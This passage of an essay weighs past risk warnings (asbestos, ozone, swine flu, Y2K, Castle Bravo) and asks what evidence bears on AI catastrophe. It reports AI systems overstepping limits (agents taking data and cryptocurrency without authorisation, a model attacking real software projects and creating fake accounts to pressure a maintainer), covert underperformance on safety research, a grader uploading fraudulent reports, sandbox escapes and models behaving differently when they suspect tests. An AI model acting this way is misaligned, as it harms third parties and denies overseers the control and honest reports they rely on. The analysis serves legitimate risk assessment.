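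Hansen and Tickner's definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism did harm because parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. A baseless scare can also stay in the "unsettled" row for decades because harmlessness is very hard to prove. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had by then listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The table can also list a risk as real even if it didn't justify the rules that governments imposed. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and their chapter appeared in a series that argues for acting early.

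The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better list for this purpose, 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had compiled it before anyone knew whether many of the warnings were true. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. So somewhat more than half of the warnings were true, at least among those that became famous.

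Mazur also looked for signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings were true more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from officials or campaigners, and when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. The warnings about AI fit these signs only partly. Hinton and Bengio are eminent scientists, but a resignation post on X is not a research report, and it appeared when the public was already angry about data centres. The signs aren't reliable for single cases. Rachel Carson's attack on the pesticide DDT came from a writer outside any research institution, soon after other chemical scares, but Hansen and Tickner class DDT as a real risk.

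### Asbestos and ozone, swine flu and saccharin

The first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, according to the European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. Britain did not ban the material completely until 1999. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so each generation of workers could look healthy after the damage was done.

In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The warning was speculative, since nobody had yet observed the damage, but it rested on chemistry that other scientists could check. In 1985, researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs. A presentation for the Collaborative on Health and the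 Environment (2013), citing figures from the United Nations Environment Programme, credits the agreement with preventing 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

In January 1976 twelve American soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Two theories about flu cycles suggested that an epidemic was due, and every earlier new strain on record had caused one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because a rare nerve disease was more common among them.

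The experts had relied on a poor set of past cases. A new strain that died out in one barracks would probably have gone unnoticed before 1976, so the strains on record were mostly those that had spread. The experts also received some evidence against the alarm in time. Researchers in England gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed symptoms, all minor.

Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism probably doesn't operate in people. Hansen and Tickner think nobody could have known that when the label was introduced, and they consider the decision reasonable. A warning can therefore be well founded and still turn out false, so the outcome alone is a poor way to judge the people who gave it.

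### Warnings that people acted on

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control might fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Only minor faults followed on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the year-2000 bug had been a hoax.

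The quiet night was almost no evidence about whether the danger had been real. Suppose a quiet night was certain if there was no danger, and 95% likely if the danger was real but repairs had been made. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, so someone who had thought the danger 50% likely should have lowered that estimate to about 49%.

Italy and South Korea did much less than the United States to prepare for the Y2K bug, and had few serious failures. That suggests that a good part of the American spending was unnecessary, though not all of it, because countries that did little still used programs that software companies had already corrected.

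Anyone whose prediction of disaster failed can claim that it was averted because people listened. That explanation holds up only if somebody acted on the warning and the action affected the predicted cause. The ozone warning passes this test easily, since governments restricted the gases and scientists then measured chlorine in the atmosphere levelling off and beginning to fall. The 1920s fear that another world war would end civilisation fails it, because the League of Nations didn't prevent the war and civilisation survived. AI may produce another ambiguous case, because if companies spend more on safety and nothing terrible happens by 2035, both sides will be able to say they were right.

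### What survivors can't see

Historians can't find a human extinction in the records, because they would not exist if one had happened. Some writers think this makes the past look safer than it was, much as interviewing old soldiers would make a war seem less deadly than it was. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

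*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a real safety assessment that the problem affected. Before an American particle collider opened, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. Even in a universe where such collisions destroy most planets, everybody alive would be living on one that had survived. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets form, since observers in a dangerous universe would tend to find themselves on a planet that formed early, before many had been destroyed. They put the risk below one in a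 trillion per year.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the missing histories do not bias estimates of catastrophic risk in the way several writers have claimed.

Suppose the chance of human extinction per century is either 1% or 50%, and both seem equally likely at first. Humanity would survive ten centuries about 90% of the time in the first case and about 0.1% of the time in the second, so surviving that long favours the 1% figure by about 900 to 1. People who accept the anthropic shadow argument reply that survival favours neither figure, because only survivors can ask the question, and they would see a past without extinction in both cases. A story by the philosopher John Leslie counts against this reply. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he would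 still be foolish not to suspect that they meant to miss.

That story supports Thomas's conclusion, though philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because nobody has ever lived alongside a superintelligence. On either view, safe years without one are no evidence about how safe it would be.

Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a theory of catastrophe also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, because people survive those and can count them. Christiano expects warnings of this kind, so his view would lose support if systems became far more capable over several years and nothing like the Hugging Face attack happened again.

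### Two nuclear calculations

Nuclear physicists twice had to calculate the effects of an explosion that nobody had yet seen. First, Bethe, Konopinski and others calculated whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on this before the first test in July 1945, when physicists already knew it would not happen. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained the reasoning in a 1946 report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released.

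Air is mostly nitrogen, and in a hot enough explosion nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. The air loses energy mainly through radiation from its hot electrons, and it is so transparent that the radiation escapes. The three physicists compared the energy gained with the energy lost at each temperature.

They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei reacted about as often as their size allowed, gave every reaction the energy of the most productive kind, and left out several effects that would have cooled the air. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was uncomfortably thin at the highest temperatures, where losses were less than three times gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that point, and in a larger fireball another process would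 drain energy faster. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

The same laboratory designed Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and that the bomb produced 15. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about particle colliders, about 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7, which the designers left out of their model. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 and produced tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. Fallout reached about 665 people on nearby islands, as well as a Japanese fishing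 boat, one of whose crew died.

Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model rather than of the theory. The designers understood the nuclear physics but applied it to too few reactions. They were excellent scientists in a mature field and knew the stakes were high, so their mistake is a warning to anyone who puts great trust in a calculation about something new.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complicates the usual story. It found that the test's 15-megaton yield was "not a total surprise". The scientific staff had asked the designers for the largest yield they thought possible, and a message of 18 February gave an upper limit that covered the actual yield. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have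 reached the islands even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud nearly as high and wide. Planners had concluded the night before that no fallout would reach the nearest inhabited atolls. The two historians worked for Los Alamos and the defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the planners, but they cite the messages by date and number.

If they are right, the upper limits held in both cases and the best guess failed. The 1946 calculation held because its assumptions were so pessimistic that an overlooked detail could make little difference. The predicted yield of 6 or 7 megatons had no such margin for error. Someone who wants to rule out a disaster should therefore calculate how bad things could be rather than rely on what is most likely to happen.

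Even a cautious calculation can contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues write the chance of a catastrophe X as

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

where A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the true figure is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher. Nearly all the risk then comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

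The formula also lowers the estimates of people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Someone whose argument makes catastrophe 99% likely, but who allows a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk in that case, should estimate the risk at 71%. A sceptic whose argument puts the risk at one in 100,000, with a 5% chance of a flaw and a 2% risk if there is one, should estimate about 0.1%. That is a hundred times the sceptic's original figure and close to the median estimate sceptics gave Rosenberg and colleagues.

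### Why actions have effects nobody planned

Lithium-7 was a gap in knowledge, but there are other ways to be surprised. The American sociologist Robert Merton set out five in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*:

- People may not know enough. In the late 1920s chemists looking for a safe refrigerant chose CFCs because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and nobody yet understood what they would do to ozone.
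- People may make mistakes, often by assuming that what was right last time will be right again. In 1957 and 1968 flu vaccine had reached Americans too late, so in 1976 officials hurried to vaccinate everyone.
- People may want one result so badly that they ignore the others. Wartime shipyards packed ships with asbestos to stop fires, decades after the first warnings about it.
- People may act on a value without asking where it leads. Merton took his example from Max Weber, who argued that Protestants who worked hard and lived simply as a religious duty grew rich, and that their wealth then undermined the simple life.
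- A prediction may change what people do. Karl Marx expected workers to grow steadily poorer, and Merton thought that socialist preaching had helped workers to organise and so slowed the very process Marx predicted.

Unplanned effects can also be good, so their existence is not by itself a reason to act or to wait. The swine flu programme left the United States with a national system for tracking disease, and public anger over Castle Bravo helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

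Warnings about AI have had similar effects. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what another company might do with advanced AI. OpenAI's success with ChatGPT then sped up the race that Coxon later resigned over. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning people not to build advanced AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it.

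## What counts as evidence about systems not yet built

Judging whether a future AI system would obey its operators takes evidence about AI itself, which CFCs and hydrogen bombs can't provide. People in the dispute draw on four kinds: theory, experiments on present models, incidents and trends. Each kind needs some assumption to connect what people can examine now with a system that hasn't been built.

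Theory is evidence about a future system only if that system resembles the one in the argument. The physicists who worked out whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air had equations for the bomb they were building. Russell's coffee robot shows that a machine with one overriding goal would resist shutdown, but not whether anyone will build such a machine. Experiments on present models are evidence about later models only if the later ones behave in the same way. Incidents provide evidence from the real world, but the public hears only about those that somebody noticed and reported. Trends can be projected furthest into the future, but they hold only while whatever drives them continues.

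Researchers can also test a claim about future systems by looking for a trend in current ones. If greater capability alone made models misbehave more, more capable models should cheat more. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating by five leading models in hacking exercises with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, although nobody had prompted them to. UK AISI treats these percentages as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating. It found no clear link with capability, but thought the way a company trains a model mattered a great deal. That is mildly good news, since companies can change their training. It also makes a well-behaved model a poor guide to its successor, which its makers will have trained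 differently.

### The demand for direct evidence

The sceptics in the eight-week debate wanted to see a dangerous ability before becoming more concerned. That is a sensible default, because frightening arguments are easy to construct and many have predicted harms that never happened. The usual reply is that direct evidence of a permanent loss of control would come too late to use. Aircraft makers can bend a test wing on the ground until it snaps and lose only that wing. Nobody can test a permanent loss of control over AI this way, because the test would have to cause the catastrophe.

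The reply is correct about the final event, but anyone who predicts an irreversible disaster can make it, including the people who feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. It explains why one kind of evidence is missing but doesn't provide any other kind.

Researchers can still look in existing systems for the behaviors that escaping control would involve. A system that escaped would have to go beyond the limits people had set, and would probably hide what it was doing and behave better when it thought somebody was checking. People can recover when a weak system does any of these things. The disagreement is then about how much it means when researchers find these behaviors, and how much it means when they don't.

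### When a lack of warning signs should reassure

A lack of signs is evidence of safety only as far as signs would have appeared if the danger were real, as with the water meter in the leaking house. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the companies, carrying on as they are, will lose control of a future system. Researchers then look for a warning sign in present models. Let *d* be the chance that they find it if the danger is real, and *f* the chance that they find it if the danger isn't. If they find nothing, the odds of danger are multiplied by

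$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

and if they find the sign, by *d*/*f*. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | *d* | *f* | Estimate if no sign appears | Estimate if the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests on capable models | 80% | 20% | 6% | 50% |
| Models too weak to show much | 25% | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| A dangerous system hides the sign | 10% | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| A rare sign, almost never seen without danger | 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 71% |

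If good tests find nothing, the estimate falls from 20% to about 6%, and sceptics can fairly cite that result. Finding nothing in weak models barely changes the estimate. For example, no chess program has ever resisted being switched off, but this isn't reassuring, because none could have. If a dangerous system would hide its tendencies better than a harmless one hides its blunders, a clean record is slightly worrying and an obvious blunder is slightly reassuring.

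A sceptic might complain that people worried about AI treat any incident as confirmation but take no reassurance from a year without one. The complaint is fair if a dangerous system would usually produce such incidents. If they are rare even with dangerous systems and almost never happen with safe ones, both reactions are reasonable.

The sign also has to reach the person judging the risk. Suppose a company notices only half of the signs and publishes only half of those it notices. An outsider then sees the sign 20% of the time instead of 80% if the danger is real, and 5% instead of 20% if it isn't. Finding nothing in public lowers an initial 20% estimate that the danger is real only to about 17%.

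Companies missed warning signs in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a database of incidents that leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

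A behaviour that researchers don't find in one generation of models may appear in the next. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on research into more than 30 systems. According to the law firm CMS's summary in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could deliberately underperform when researchers prompted them to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. Eleven months after the AISI report, OpenAI reported that its flagship model had been doing poor work on safety research without disclosing it. People dispute whether this was deliberate in the institute's sense, but it is a reason to reconsider any reassurance drawn from the earlier finding.

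### The published incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to publish reports of misbehaving agents, and it had published 19 by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of the incidents took place in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, so the public record on 1 July showed very little.

In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, an agent paid for part of its task with someone else's cryptocurrency. Both agents' written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical, but both went ahead. In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

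The cases are alarming because they involve different systems and victims. In some of them, the agent had the right objection in its own reasoning, but it made no difference. There may also be far more cases. According to Michael Parekh's *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026), Axios reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

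The Los Angeles Times columnist who rejected the extinction warnings blames the people in charge. He writes that OpenAI deliberately disabled guardrails that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that managers left other systems to run unattended. OpenAI warned that the 19 reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, as Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* noted. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the reports come from ten thousand tasks or ten million.

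Bengio thinks OpenAI's automated graders may have rewarded cheating during training whenever they failed to notice it, making the model more likely to cheat again. That would be a human mistake, as the columnist says, but it would also leave the model with a lasting tendency to cheat that tighter security would not remove.

UK AISI's own accident in July is one of the few that outsiders have examined closely. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project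 and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported no real-world harm.

The door was certainly open. The model also had an excuse, because its reasoning often treated the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the exercise in simulation. They found that the model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This is the best evidence against blaming the open door alone, but it fits equally well with a malicious system and with one that fails to apply what it knows.

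A better way to test whether unclear instructions explain a model's misbehaviour is to state the limits plainly and see how much remains. In a later simulation, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the behaviour fell substantially when the researchers told the model that anything they had not listed was out of bounds. Unclear instructions therefore caused a good part of the problem. Attacks that continue under clear instructions are harder to blame on whoever wrote the task.

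Future incident counts need the same care, because OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, so successful break-ins should become rarer whichever explanation is right. Attempts per thousand tasks would be a more useful measure, and OpenAI could publish that figure because it now monitors all of this traffic. It has itself argued that decisions about AI need evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

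### Poor work on safety research

In August, OpenAI's staff noticed that the model Astra was inventing obstacles and abandoning working solutions when they used it for safety research. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to a different model.

OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The two tasks in a pair were technically identical, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items on the safety version and 16% on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* gives the details that matter most for interpretation:

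- When OpenAI excluded the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap was still 5 percentage points.
- It was still 4.7 points without the runs in which Astra's written reasoning recorded a decision to hold back help.
- It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every run in which that reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz collected the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, called the finding "terrifying if true". Soares thought a surprise of this kind was a reason to back off from letting AI improve itself. The fear, Mowshowitz explains, is that a model that sabotages safety work could help make its successors misaligned too.

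An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the model was merely uncomfortable with jobs such as training other models to break their rules. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, thought safety research resembles what a model learns to refuse, but not closely enough for it to refuse openly. The evidence mostly supports their explanations. The gap grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, which would be expected if the model was overly cautious but not if it was planning to obstruct safety work. OpenAI searched a large amount of the model's written reasoning and found no sign of a strategy, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

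Here too, people may have contributed to the problem. One of the automated graders that OpenAI used in training scored quietly withholding help somewhat higher than refusing or doing the whole job, though OpenAI could not establish that this caused the problem.

The behaviour could do harm even if the motives behind it were innocent. Researchers may drop a method because of poor results that were the assistant's fault. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and people found it because they were annoyed.

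If caution is the cause, Astra should do worse on anything that looks dangerous, whatever its purpose, but if Astra works against safety research as such, it should also do worse on harmless safety tasks. A researcher could therefore compare a harmless safety project, such as a program that measures honesty, with capability work that looks hazardous. Keltan, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has already made a rough comparison. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Keltan told another user, Janus, that Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into videos about extinction risk but not into work for a youth arts charity. Making a video is hardly dangerous, so this suggests that Astra works against safety research rather than being cautious. But it is the impression of one person, who admits to disliking OpenAI, and the two kinds of video may differ in difficulty.

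### Models that suspect a test

A clean result on a safety test is weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also used tools that read the model's internal state to identify transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to influence something the model chose to do. These made up 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models, according to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

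Alarmingly, developers may increasingly be measuring how models behave when they suspect they are being tested. Watching models in ordinary use could correct for that, but several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). People write these tests, though, and many are recognizable as tests, so a model that notices an implausible story is perceptive but not necessarily deceitful. OpenAI also found that some models heeded warnings *more* often in real use than in tests, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't necessarily make its results look better.

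Researchers can measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour by giving it the same task with that suspicion raised and lowered, and comparing the results. Cheema complains that Anthropic published how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested but little or nothing about how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed its behaviour.

That gap matters for the best news in the 2026 record. Anthropic weakened a sandbox on purpose and ran its models through over 1,800 scenarios there, most of which had no solution inside it. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The three models came out within a year. If the behavior reflected a tendency that grows with intelligence and resists correction, it should not have fallen so far in more capable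 models. The results support the deflationary reading, since people built the weak sandbox, set the tasks that could not be solved inside it, and then trained most of the problem away.

Suspicion could account for some of the fall. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in a share *a* of the scenarios and always behaved itself in those. Its rate in the remaining scenarios would then be

$$\frac{3.1\%}{1-a}$$

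If *a* is 43%, the rate is 5.4%, far below 39%. For the improvement to be entirely illusory, *a* would have to be about 92%. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, so it is only a rough guide to the sandbox. But it measures suspicion that appeared to affect what the model did, which is the kind that matters here, and it is well below 92%, so most of the improvement is probably real.

The sandbox results also seem relevant outside the sandbox, since Mythos 5, which scored worst, was the model that attacked real people in July. A lower rate of incidents per task in ordinary use, counted by someone other than Anthropic, would be much stronger confirmation.

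OpenAI reported an even larger improvement. It built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which the model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra completed simulated attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI's runs, far more often than Sol. Both results could be right, because the tests differ in their details. A score of 0% on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another, particularly when the company that trained the model also wrote the test.

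### How fast capability is growing

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, matched human performance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

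About six months is a very short time for anyone who had relied on such puzzles to show that machines can't cope with new situations. An independent organisation runs the benchmark, so OpenAI did not grade its own results.

Companies might still have trained their models on similar puzzles after the test appeared, so the most informative score is the one that new models get on a new kind of test the day it comes out. If these first scores stay near 1% with each new test, models are learning particular kinds of test. If the scores rise, models are getting better at unfamiliar problems in general, and a sceptic's list of things AI can't do will be a poor guide to what it can do a year later.

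Speeding up AI research matters more for the warnings, because I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on it. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its threshold for speeding up research. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic cannot be confident of this after METR's report. METR's figure refers to a different internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close in capability. OpenAI has been readier to acknowledge that its own model reached such a threshold. According to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

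Biology tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.2 suggest where AI may stop being helpful in research. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz quotes passages in which Anthropic found the model good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new and which details mattered.

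An assistant with those weaknesses could still produce METR's figure. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest went at its old speed, research would go faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). A factor of 1.9 requires *s* to be 47%, and a factor of 3 requires 67%. Writing code and running experiments could easily make up 47% of the work, so research could go nearly twice as fast before AI had contributed any important ideas. But if people still had to do 30% of the work at their old speed, the factor could never exceed about 3.3, which is Thorstad's point about the slowest stage.

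If AI is only taking over the engineering, METR's factor should level off at around 2 or 3 in later estimates. If the factor keeps rising well past that, AI must be supplying ideas too, and the sceptics will have lost one of their better reasons for doubting an explosion.

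## Whether the chance of catastrophe can be given a number

If METR's next estimates are higher, careful readers should worry more about an intelligence explosion. How much more depends on their starting estimate. Many people in the debate already have one, which they call their p(doom), the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe, usually extinction. Hubinger's is above 10% and Yampolskiy's is 99%. The median sceptic in the eight-week debate finished at 0.12%, about 1/800 of Yampolskiy's figure.

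After Coxon resigned, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and a columnist at the American political news site Talking Points Memo made fun of them. The columnist imagined them introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "a 50+ guy", and thought they were putting probabilities on things that nobody has any framework for. The columnist accepted that extinction may be a real risk, but would rather people discussed a rogue system seizing the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid, because people can picture that and ask how it might happen.

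### Where a number could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful version of this complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability, but they object to governments acting on these estimates. A state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and they think a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways.

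One way to estimate the chance of catastrophe is to count similar cases. An insurer can look up how often drivers in a city crash, and a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for selling insurance. People have tried this for AI using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases helps estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

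Another way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics, so they can estimate how often huge ones happen, although nobody has seen one. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

The remaining option is judgement. People often trust a forecaster's judgement because of a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show who is good at estimating very small risks. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. But their forecasts differ only for events less than 1% likely, and their scores on those are almost the same. With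 one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the same scoring method gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who said "zero" if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster does well to round up. This second reason is weak for extinction, since nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

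In a footnote they grant that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because people use the high estimates to justify restrictions. That is reasonable in a political argument, where whoever wants to restrict others should carry the burden of proof, but it is a poor rule for estimating the risk, which requires counting errors in both directions.

### What refusing a number commits someone to

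Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what the range is. Narayanan and Kapoor also came close to giving a figure when Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit near 0.015%.

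The philosopher Huw Price makes a more general point. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that there is no alternative to rough probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Suppose a safety rule costs *C*, and would cut the chance of a disaster costing *L* by a fraction *r*. The rule is worth its cost if the chance is greater than

$$\frac{C}{rL}$$

If a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when that chance is above 0.2%. A legislator who votes against the rule because "nobody can know the chance" has acted as if the chance were below 0.2%.

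This holds only for someone who is weighing costs against benefits. If the legislator doubts that the rule would halve anything, or thinks that the state has no business making it, we can't infer anything about the risk from the vote. Even without these objections, the vote gives only an upper or lower limit on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor can often avoid the problem by choosing policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, but that doesn't help with a policy that makes sense only if the risk is high, such as a long halt to training. A reader who commented on their essay pointed out that if nobody can say how big the risk is, nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary.

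Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the disaster, asked the engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. There had been only 24 earlier shuttle flights, so the engineers were relying mostly on judgement. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' rough estimate was far more accurate than the managers' figure, but the engineers knew the shuttle. Price concedes that AI researchers have a much less direct link to a system nobody has built.

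### How the forecasters of 2022 have done

The most thorough attempt to put numbers on these risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams and could win money for changing other people's minds. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

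Few people changed their minds. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them putting it at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less.

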